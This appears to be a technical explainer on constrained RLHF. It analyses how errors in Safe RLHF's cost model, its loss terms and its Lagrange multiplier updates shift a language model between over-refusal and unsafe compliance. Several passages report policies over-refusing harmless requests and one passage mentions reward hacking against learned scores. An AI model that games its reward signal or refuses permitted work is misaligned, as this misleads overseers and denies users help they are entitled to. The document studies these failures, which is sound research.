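# How errors in the cost model shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in constrained RLHF

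## Constrained RLHF with separate reward and cost models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Constrained RLHF adds a cost model, which learns to estimate how harmful each answer is. Developers then train the language model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its average estimated harm under a chosen limit. Because the limit applies to estimated harm, if the cost model rates harmless answers as harmful, or harmful ones as harmless, the language model learns something its developers did not intend.

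### Preference pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes standard RLHF in three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high reward. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

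Annotators supply comparisons while the reward model has to supply numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. It puts the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, an annotator has a predicted 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. The reward model is fitted to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them. The model therefore ranks answers but has no natural zero. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but a limit on harm needs some point at which "unsafe" begins.

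A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chased reward and nothing else would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges for drift. The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and train against the objective

maximise E[R] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from that of its frozen copy, the reference policy, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. For a fixed reward model, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers. At β = 0.1, it makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely. A smaller β thus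 means stronger optimisation, although a real training run may stop well short of the theoretical optimum.

### Why a single score causes trouble

Developers could combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a single reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic and documented the problems in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers asked a model for help in some conversations, picking the better answer at each step, and tried to provoke it in others, picking the more harmful answer. The team trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture.

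Reward models trained on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data did far worse than chance when tested on the other kind. A model with no information about harm would score around 50% on the harmlessness test, so a score well below that means that the features it had learned to associate with helpful answers were more common in the harmful ones. For example, a more complete plan for a bank robbery is both more helpful and more harmful. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this scoring problem, and larger models handled the mixture better than small ones.

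The reinforcement learning stage was more difficult. Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive prompt and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A bare refusal scores very well on a hostile prompt, and learning to recognise hostile prompts is much easier than learning to be useful. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful answer, so the comparisons showed the policy what to avoid but included almost no good replies to harmful requests. The team partly restored the balance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but they had to make this adjustment by hand, and a single score does not directly measure how much harm the policy still does.

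### Safe RLHF: two judgments, two models, one constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness at the annotation stage. Its running example is a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the law, while the other describes the planning and patience required. An annotator who must give one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Judging each separately is easy, because the second answer is both more helpful and more harmful.

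The annotation procedure comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from an overlapping group of researchers. Crowdworkers first check each question and answer against fourteen categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark the pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues compared this with a single overall ranking of the same answers. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall ranking, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In the researchers' own checks, the approval rate was at least 90% with separate rankings and below 80% with a single ranking. The gain in agreement was modest, and annotators still disagreed on safety about a third of the time.

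The team fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings in the usual way, and fits a cost model to both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels set a zero point, which a plain Bradley-Terry model lacks, so a cost above zero should mean the answer is unsafe and a cost below zero should mean it is safe.

Dai and colleagues first write down the goal that one would naturally want: maximise expected reward, subject to the condition that the estimated cost is at or below zero for every prompt and every answer the policy can give. They then drop it, with the brief explanation that guaranteeing this is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. The difficulty is easy enough to reconstruct. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of words, so a rule about every possible answer is a rule that almost no policy satisfies. Training also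 looks at only a few sampled answers per prompt and improves the policy by estimating averages over those samples. An average fits into that procedure and a universal guarantee does not. The condition therefore becomes

maximise E[R] subject to E[Ĉ] ≤ τ,

where Ĉ is the cost model's output, E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, and τ is the threshold. (Notation varies here in a way that can mislead. Dai and colleagues write the threshold as −d, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses d for the threshold itself.)

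Under this relaxation, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still give some unsafe answers. Suppose τ is −3 and a policy gives twenty answers, nineteen with an estimated cost of −4 and one with an estimated cost of +16. The average is exactly −3, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though the cost model scores one answer in twenty as flagrantly unsafe. Lowering the threshold leaves more margin, which makes unsafe answers rarer in practice but does not forbid them. Slides for the conference talk *Safe RLHF* (2024) describe d as a way "to overshoot the constraint", and in the experiments the threshold was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the averaged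 constraint.

To solve the constrained problem the team uses a Lagrangian, which turns a limit into a price. With the KL penalty included, the training problem is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[R] − λ · (E[Ĉ] − τ) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the average estimated cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the cost is below it. In effect, the policy is always maximising R − λĈ, so Chittepu and colleagues call the best value of λ a shadow price for harmfulness. The technique is much older than language models. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning had used it to keep agents within limits on damage or risk, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as often the most practical way to train a policy under a constraint.

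### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

In their 2023 experiments, Dai and colleagues began with their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instruction-following. They chose it partly because it would give both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. They then ran the whole pipeline three times. In each round they sampled answers from the latest model, paid crowdworkers to annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts (red teaming) and added the successful attacks to the prompt set. The three resulting models are Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

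Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also had judges compare the models' answers in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores. Human judges put Beaver-v3 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 points above it on harmlessness, which under the usual Elo formula corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31 points.

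Dai and colleagues also tested whether adjusting λ during training helped. They trained seven policies with fixed weights on estimated cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did less well than Safe RLHF. This result is only suggestive, because in theory a policy trained to the optimum at a fixed weight equal to the final λ is the same policy the Lagrangian method is meant to find. Safe RLHF's advantage must then come from the path training took, or from the right weight falling between the ones they tried.

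The headline figures rest on human labels, which makes them better evidence than the early results in *BeaverTails*, where a cost model measured the fall in the cost of Alpaca-7B's answers after Safe RLHF. A cost model that misjudges some kind of answer would misjudge it in that measurement too. Still, the prompts behind the headline figures leaned heavily towards safety. The team wrote some of them around its fourteen harm categories and took others from its own red teaming. The crowdworkers who judged the answers also worked within the same project as those who had labelled the training data. The evaluation would therefore not have shown whether the project's idea of harm was too broad.

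One published example hints that Beaver-v3 may be overcautious. The red team asked the models to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 gave some, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused and briefly defended universal schooling, which they present as the improvement. A teacher setting a debate exercise might well prefer Beaver-v2's answer.

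In *Safe RLHF* (ICLR 2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues explain that long training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its scores by exploiting the models' mistakes. So they compared checkpoints from different stages of a run, using human judgment on a small test set along with learned scores, and kept one from before reward hacking set in. Limiting harm therefore depended on human evaluation as well as the cost model.

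### Estimated cost, true harm and the operating point

The objective contains the cost model's estimate Ĉ, not the true harm C, which is the score a fully informed judge would give the same answer on the same scale. The cost model's error on an answer is Ĉ − C. Nobody can observe C. Human labels are the closest substitute, but they are noisy, as the annotators' disagreement shows.

Overestimation is a positive error, in which the cost model scores an answer as more harmful than it is. For example, if a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day and the policy gives the correct figure, an informed judge might score the answer at −3, while the cost model scores it at +2 because its training data contained that vocabulary mostly in prompts about overdoses. Underestimation is a negative error, as when a persuasive piece of medical misinformation should score +4 but the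 cost model gives it −3. A cost model has a blind spot when it scores an entire kind of harmful answer as safe.

An error in the cost model can affect training even if it does not change the sign of an answer's cost. The sign marks the answer as safe or unsafe, but the training objective uses the cost itself, multiplied by λ. If a safe answer gets a cost of −1 instead of −5, it still counts as safe, but the policy becomes less likely to give it, and the average cost moves closer to the threshold or past it.

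These errors eventually change the policy's operating point, which consists of its over-refusal and unsafe compliance rates. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the policy refuses, and unsafe compliance is the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully. Both rates are needed because it is trivial to make either one perfect alone. A policy that refuses everything, for example, has 0% unsafe compliance but 100% over-refusal. The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% concerns only unsafe compliance. The rise in helpfulness makes it unlikely that Beaver-v3 just refused more, but a pairwise comparison of answers does not isolate refusals of harmless requests, and Dai and colleagues report no separate rate for them.

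### Weak supervisors and strong policies

Errors in the cost model become more worrying when the policy is the more capable of the two. The standard experimental treatment of that situation is Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, and studied an analogy in which a small model supervises a large one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, let it label fresh examples with whatever mistakes it made, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. Their summary statistic is the performance gap recovered,

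(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 70% after training on weak labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels, because it learned the intended task without copying all of the weak model's mistakes. When the task was to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT answers, it usually recovered only about 10%. This result is more relevant here because a cost model is itself a preference model. Strong models also overfitted to their supervisors' mistakes. Where the gap in size was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*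 (2025) likewise traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective in a theoretical analysis, and warns against training the strong model for too long.

Burns and colleagues trained strong models to reproduce labels and did not study reinforcement learning. In constrained RLHF, the policy generates its own answers and shifts towards those with a high R − λĈ, including any that score well by mistake. A good result in their setting would therefore give only limited reassurance about constrained RLHF.

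Safe RLHF does not fill the gap because it did not test a weak cost model, meaning one that is smaller or less capable than the policy, or has learned from poorer labels. Dai and colleagues built both the reward model and the cost model from LLaMA-7B, which is the same size as the policy and is the pretrained model from which Alpaca-7B descends. Some later work uses a cost model much larger than the policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls the Safe RLHF objective the standard one for constrained RLHF, tests its algorithm on a policy of 70 million parameters with the seven-billion-parameter cost model that the Safe RLHF team released, which is about a hundred times larger.

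## Why a cost model misjudges harm

A cost model learns about harm entirely from annotators' judgments, which a loss function turns into scores. Both the judgments and the loss function can introduce errors. One recent criticism of Safe RLHF attributes much of the error to the loss function.

### Ranking terms and label terms

In each pair of answers to a prompt, call the one that annotators ranked as more harmful A and the other B. Dai and colleagues train the cost model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

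−log σ(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)) − log σ(s_A · Ĉ(A)) − log σ(s_B · Ĉ(B)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The ranking term, on the left, is the Bradley-Terry loss with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". It is small when A's cost is well above B's. The two label terms are small when unsafe answers have costs well above zero and safe answers have costs well below it.

Suppose answer A is unsafe with a cost of +2 and answer B is safe with a cost of −1. The ranking term is then 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for A and 0.31 for B. Subtracting 5 from both costs gives −3 and −6, which puts the unsafe answer on the safe side of zero. The ranking term is still 0.05 because the gap between the costs is still 3, but A's label term rises to 3.05, so only the label terms penalise the mistake.

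Annotators compare answers only within a prompt, so rankings alone leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A cost model trained only on rankings could add 4 to the cost of every answer about medicines and subtract 4 from every answer about tax without changing its loss. With λ fixed, these shifts would not change which answer the policy prefers for a given prompt, because all the candidates shift equally, but they would change the average cost that training compares with τ. Without the safety labels, the threshold has no reference point, and as Dai and colleagues point out, the method reduces to maximising reward minus a fixed multiple of cost.

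A ranking of two answers reveals little about whether either is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF team's public dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected answers safe, so it considered both answers unsafe in at least 80% of the pairs. "Preferred" in PKU-SafeRLHF means only the safer of two answers, so the 82.2% is not an error rate. In 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o-mini considered both answers safe at least 80% of the time. A cost model trained only on the rankings could not learn from them that most pairs are unsafe in the first dataset and safe in the second.

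Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms by imagining a borderline answer whose cost is zero. They treat an unsafe label as a judgment that the answer is more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe label as a judgment that it is less harmful. On this reading, σ(Ĉ) is the predicted probability that an annotator will call the answer unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of zero, about 95% at +3 and about 5% at −3. The reading is only approximate because the ranking term also affects the costs. In the second and third rounds, the team added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared cost, which pulls every cost towards zero.

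The ranking term is useful even though the labels already locate zero. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a policy against the raw output of a plain safety classifier. Harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less than it did under Safe RLHF. Training gives a classifier little incentive to separate a bad answer from a worse one once it puts both firmly on the unsafe side, but a policy that starts out giving bad answers needs a signal that shows which direction is better.

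### Can the rankings overwhelm the labels?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue that the ranking term also causes errors. When two harmless answers are compared, the model has to give one of them a higher cost. They claim that enough such comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above zero despite its label, because k answers to a prompt produce k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Five answers, for example, produce ten comparisons and five labels.

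Their worked example has two safe answers, one slightly more harmful than the other. They hold the cost of the less harmful answer at −0.9 and look for the cost of the other, C₂, at which the upward pull of the comparisons balances the downward pull of the labels:

labels × σ(C₂) = comparisons × σ(−0.9 − C₂).

Five answers give twice as many comparisons as labels, and at that ratio the balance comes at a score of about +0.1. The cost model therefore rates the answer as slightly unsafe, although it is safe and labeled safe.

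The arithmetic is correct, but the weighting differs from the one in Safe RLHF's loss, which includes both answers' labels with every pair. An answer that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times, so there are always two label terms for each ranking term, however many answers a prompt has. Setting comparisons equal to labels in the equation above gives C₂ = −0.45, exactly half the other answer's cost. The same ratio would hold for any negative value of the other cost.

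The result extends to any number of answers. Suppose the highest cost among the safe answers is zero or above. In every pair containing that answer, its label pulls its cost down with a force of σ(Ĉ), which is at least ½. The ranking term pulls the cost up only in pairs where annotators judged this answer the more harmful one. The other answer in such a pair must also be safe, because the *BeaverTails* procedure always ranks safe answers as less harmful than unsafe ones. Its cost is therefore no higher, so the upward force is at most ½. The two forces can be equal only when both costs are exactly zero, and this does not last, because both terms pull the other answer's cost down. The highest-scoring safe answer therefore moves down from any cost of zero or above. By the same reasoning, the lowest-scoring unsafe answer moves up from any cost of zero or below.

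The counter-example holds if each label counts once per answer while the comparisons accumulate, but only if the less harmful answer's cost also stays near zero. In the actual loss, both terms pull that cost further down, and as it falls, the upward pull on the more harmful answer weakens. If the cost were −5 instead of −0.9, the example would need about 150 answers to a prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues collected between three and six.

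A second calculation by Pandit and colleagues has a simpler problem. They give a safe answer a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one a cost of +2.61, which is the correct order, yet report a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2. They have put the safe answer in the formula's position for the more harmful answer. With the answers in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44, most of it from the term for the safe answer's label, so the loss does not penalise the correct ordering.

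This argument treats each answer's cost as a number that training can adjust independently. A real cost model computes all its costs with the same network, so learning about one answer changes the costs of others, and a safe answer may still end up above zero. The argument shows only that the loss itself doesn't push it there. The milder part of the criticism still holds, because the ranking term makes a safe answer's cost depend partly on which other answers it was compared with. A safe answer repeatedly judged less safe than other safe answers ends up with a cost closer to zero than its label alone would give it.

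### Accuracy on held-out answers

If rankings routinely outweighed labels, Safe RLHF's cost models should have been poor at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues tested them on held-out data from each round, along with a unified model trained on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

| Cost model | Ranks a pair correctly | Classifies an answer correctly as safe or unsafe |
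|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The share of answers the cost model misclassified rose from 4.4% in the first round to 15.5% in the second. The first-round answers came from Alpaca-7B and fall into two fairly distinct groups, safe and unsafe. In later rounds, the answers came from models that had already learned to avoid the more obvious kinds of harm, and some of the prompts came from successful attacks. Such answers may well be harder to classify. The comparison isn't clean, because the team also introduced the penalty on squared costs in the second round.

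If later answers really are harder to judge, the first cost model was less accurate during policy training than its first-round figure implies. It learned from Alpaca-7B's answers and then supervised a policy whose answers were becoming less like them. The policy's answers came to resemble the second-round data, on which even a cost model trained for that data made more than three times as many mistakes. Training on a wider range of answers may also reduce accuracy, since the unified model, trained on data from all three rounds, ranked pairs less accurately than any of the models trained on a single round.

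Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that have opposite effects on a policy. An error rate of 14% on a thousand answers means about 140 mistakes. These could be harmless answers scored as unsafe, harmful answers scored as safe, or any mixture. The table doesn't show which, or whether the mistakes cluster in particular topics, as they would if the cost model had a blind spot.

### Label noise and the rules behind the labels

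The labels are themselves uncertain. On the *BeaverTails* data, crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safe/unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. The 66.53% agreement on safety in the *Safe RLHF* experiments probably also refers to rankings, since the paper reports it alongside the agreement on a single overall ranking. A cost model that classifies about 85% of answers correctly therefore predicts the labels about as well as one annotator predicts another's.

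The annotation process allowed some error. Out of about 200 applicants, Dai and colleagues kept the 70 whose answers matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked. They considered full agreement unrealistic and too expensive, and thought that insisting on it might impose their own biases on the annotators. The *BeaverTails* crowdworkers also recorded how confident they were in each judgment, but the Safe RLHF loss has no term for confidence, so every label counts equally regardless of how sure the annotator was.

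Random labeling mistakes mostly shrink the cost model's predictions toward zero. Suppose that annotators err independently, at the same rate on every answer. An agreement rate of 81.68% between two annotators then implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time. A cost model that fitted such labels perfectly would predict a 90% chance of an unsafe label for even the most harmful answer, which corresponds to a cost of about +2.2. The safest answers would have a cost of about −2.2. The ranking term can stretch the scale beyond these limits. Noise of this kind doesn't change the sign of the costs, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones.

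Labeling mistakes are worse when they consistently lean in one direction. An answer counts as safe only if it is clear of all fourteen harm categories, so one wrong flag gets a harmless answer labeled unsafe. If annotators wrongly raised each flag just 1% of the time, independently of the others, they would mark about 13% of harmless answers unsafe. Some categories are also very broad. Dai and colleagues define the category for controversial topics and politics as discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. An annotator who applied this definition literally would mark a balanced summary of an election dispute as unsafe, and a cost model trained on enough such labels would learn that political discussion is harmful.

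Whether a label is wrong can also depend on whose rules one applies. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging content under whatever safety rules its operator supplies, found that labels in existing benchmarks flip when the rules change. In *BeaverTails*, a refusal can be a safe answer to a harmful question, while many moderation datasets treat the intent of the question as part of the harm. *CourtGuard* also cites mismatches between a dataset's categories and the hazard lists of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, and predicts that flips will be common in the borderline cases on which the *BeaverTails* annotators disagreed. Errors in judging harm can therefore be measured only against a fixed set of rules.

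Some labels are also outright mistakes, although their frequency is hard to establish. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives one example from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which a user asks how to conceal a licence plate in order to take petrol without paying. The answer marked as safer gives muddled advice about hiding the plate in the boot of the car, while the other only asks whether anything would help. The paper calls the labels effectively inverted, which is a reasonable description of this pair, though neither answer would help much with the theft.

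### Unfamiliar answers

The cost model's training data cover a narrow range of conversations. In the smaller *BeaverTails* release, prompts average about 14 words and answers, generated by Alpaca-7B, average about 61. The prompts are the opening questions of dialogues from red-teaming collections. Safe RLHF also uses single questions and answers, and its first-round prompts came mainly from public safety datasets. Such data therefore leave out long technical answers and harm that builds up over several turns.

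The choice of prompts can also lead the cost model to mistake a topic for harm. When nearly everyone who mentions poison in the training data is asking how to use it, the word becomes a good predictor of an unsafe label. This prediction works well on held-out data from the same collections but fails when a toxicology student asks about poison. Test accuracies like those above cannot reveal this problem, because the test answers come from the same sources as the training answers.

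A small cost model may make more errors. Safe RLHF's cost models were as large as the policy, and the later ones had an error rate of about 15% on familiar material. Bai and colleagues found that smaller reward models coped less well with a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. If this also holds for cost models, a smaller cost model would make more mistakes than the table suggests, even before the policy produced unfamiliar responses.

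### Alarming words and a missing scale

Pandit and colleagues claim that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. They report its scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful and 0.5 is the dividing line. Advice on killing time at an airport scored 0.586, an explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison scored 0.598, and tips for crushing the competition at a bake sale scored 0.724. A refusal to help someone obtain sensitive information from government databases scored 0.70, apparently because it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A refusal to help a user find a good place to commit murder scored 0.985.

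A replacement classifier was built by fine-tuning the top six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safe conversation. The training set was 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings, and it deliberately included harmless answers that contain alarming words. The new classifier scored the airport answer 0.018, the forensic answer 0.02 and the murder refusal 0.076. It correctly classified 47 of 48 held-out examples, an encouraging result from a very small test.

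They also compared the two cost models on Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The new classifier passed 786 answers as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, and the experts confirmed 86. About 91% of the answers each model classified as safe were safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model identified at most 12% of all the safe answers.

These figures are difficult to interpret because a Safe RLHF cost has no upper or lower limit, and Pandit and colleagues do not explain how they converted it to a score between 0 and 1. The natural choice is σ(Ĉ), which converts a cost of zero to 0.5 and would mean that the murder refusal has a cost of about +4.2. Another common method rescales the costs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the raw costs ran from −20 to +10, this method would give a clearly safe answer with a cost of −3 a score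 of 0.57, and a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly count it as unsafe.

They tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test split and report that it caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, barely above the 53.4% that a model would get by calling everything unsafe. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.54% and 95.62% on data from the same project. A different checkpoint or test split might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The mistakes look like the result of a misplaced zero point, since all 44 answers the model passed were safe. It is impossible to determine from the published numbers whether the error lies in the cost model or in the conversion.

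Results on XSTest, a public benchmark of 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, support the same conclusion. Pandit and colleagues had both cost models judge a policy's answers, then combined the results into one score, weighted 70% to harmless prompts and 30% to harmful ones. On Safe RLHF's answers, the new classifier scored 0.91 and Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07. Safe RLHF's cost model was correct on 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones, about 7% of each. A correct result on a harmful prompt appears to mean that the judge accepted the policy's refusal, so this cost model rejected nearly everything, including refusals. Sensitivity to alarming words could contribute to that, but so would a general upward shift in its cost estimates.

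A high score on this measure also does not show that a judge agrees with people. The score rises with the number of answers a judge accepts, so a lenient judge can score higher than an accurate one. Human judges gave the same set of answers a score of 0.89, slightly below the new classifier's 0.91. On a second set of answers, from the policy that Pandit and colleagues trained, the classifier counted 241 correct responses to harmless prompts and the human judges counted 225, so the classifier must have accepted at least 16 answers that people did not.

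Some of the evidence for the keyword diagnosis holds despite the uncertainty about scale, because any sensible conversion preserves the order of the costs, and that order is wrong in places. The murder refusal scored higher than an answer the human labeller considered unsafe, which suggested encrypted networks and the Tor browser to help fictional citizens smuggle information past surveillance (0.839). Here the cost model seems to have responded more to the question than to the answer. Such a mistake is easy to make because the ranking term never compares answers to different prompts, so only the labels put those answers on a common scale. Pandit and colleagues selected these examples, which do not show how often this happens.

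The comparison also changes the loss, the data and the starting model all at once, and the new classifier's starting model had already had safety training. Pandit and colleagues removed the difference in data by retraining the classifier on the Safe RLHF training split, and it then classified 97% of the 1,000 test examples correctly. Either the loss or the starting model could still account for the improvement. The improvement is also measured against the doubtful 57.8%, and it would be small against the 95.62% that Dai and colleagues reported in the first round.

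The classifier's labels are another source of overestimated harm. Pandit and colleagues mark an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's stated or presumed intent, and leave intent to future work. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer they mark as safe claims that this is impossible without a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith. Under their rule, an answer giving the novelist a realistic method would be unsafe. A judge who considered the novelist's purpose might well disagree, and by that judge's standard, even a classifier that had learned these labels perfectly would overestimate the harm.

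## How the multiplier responds to estimated harm

Errors in the cost model affect the policy in two ways. Each answer's estimated cost counts directly against that answer, and the average estimated cost sets the multiplier λ, which determines how heavily cost counts against the answers to all prompts. Overestimated harm on questions about medicines can therefore change how the policy answers questions about tax.

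### One pass through the training loop

Dai and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. At each step, the policy writes two answers to every prompt in a batch. A sampling temperature of 1.2 makes its choice of words somewhat more random than its own probabilities imply, so the batch includes some answers it would otherwise rarely give.

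The reward model and the cost model then each give the finished answer one score. Training assigns both scores to the answer's last token (a word or part of a word), and PPO estimates how much each earlier token contributed to them. The KL penalty applies to each token separately.

Training also keeps a moving average of the cost model's scores and subtracts τ from it to get the excess. The average smooths out noise between batches, but it lags behind the policy. If the policy suddenly starts giving more harmful answers, the earlier, less harmful ones keep the average low for a while.

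Training uses this excess to adjust λ, while PPO moves the policy towards a higher value of

(R − λĈ) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and estimated cost add up to 1, which keeps the updates similar in size as λ changes. The reward's weight is about 91% at λ = 0.1, 50% at λ = 1, and 10% at λ = 9.

A separate term in the update keeps training the policy on the original Alpaca examples, with a weight of 8 in the first round and 2 and 1 in the later rounds. λ does not affect this term, so the term limits how far any value of λ can move the policy away from ordinary instruction-following. The reference policy also changes between rounds, and in the second round it is Beaver-v1. If the first cost model had made Beaver-v1 overcautious, the KL penalty would therefore penalize the second-round policy for becoming less cautious.

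### The update rule in numbers

Dai and colleagues update the multiplier with

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · (average estimated cost − τ),

where k counts the updates and α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, since the slope of λ times the excess, taken with respect to ln λ, is again λ times the excess. The settings changed after the first round, while β stayed at 0.1 throughout.

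| Round | Threshold τ | Starting λ | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Suppose α is 0.04 and the average estimated cost is 0.5 above the threshold. If λ is 1, its logarithm rises by 0.02, so λ grows by about 2%. If λ is 0.1, its logarithm rises by only 0.002, so λ grows by about 0.2%. The absolute increase is about a hundred times smaller in the second case, because both λ and its growth rate are a tenth as large.

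The more common rule in safe reinforcement learning has no such dependence on λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives it as

λ(k+1) = max(λ(k) + η · (average cost − limit), 0),

and warns that users often have to set the starting value of λ by hand. With η at 0.04, an excess of 0.5 adds 0.02 to λ at every update, whatever λ is. The table compares roughly how many updates the two rules need when the excess stays at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.04.

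| Change in λ | Safe RLHF's rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 250 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 to 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 to 5 | 15 | 150 |

If the cost model underestimates harm for a while and the average estimated cost sits 0.5 below the threshold, Safe RLHF's rule lowers λ from 1 to 0.1 in about 450 updates. If the estimates then become accurate and the average moves to 0.5 above the threshold, λ takes another 450 updates to return to 1. The first 250 raise it only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the policy trains with little penalty for harm for most of the recovery. The additive rule would recover in about 45 updates. With the first-round step size of 0.01, Safe RLHF's rule would need about 1,800 updates to recover.

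Overestimated harm has a much quicker effect. At a constant excess of 0.5, λ goes from 1 to 5 in about 40 updates under Safe RLHF's rule, compared with 200 under the additive rule.

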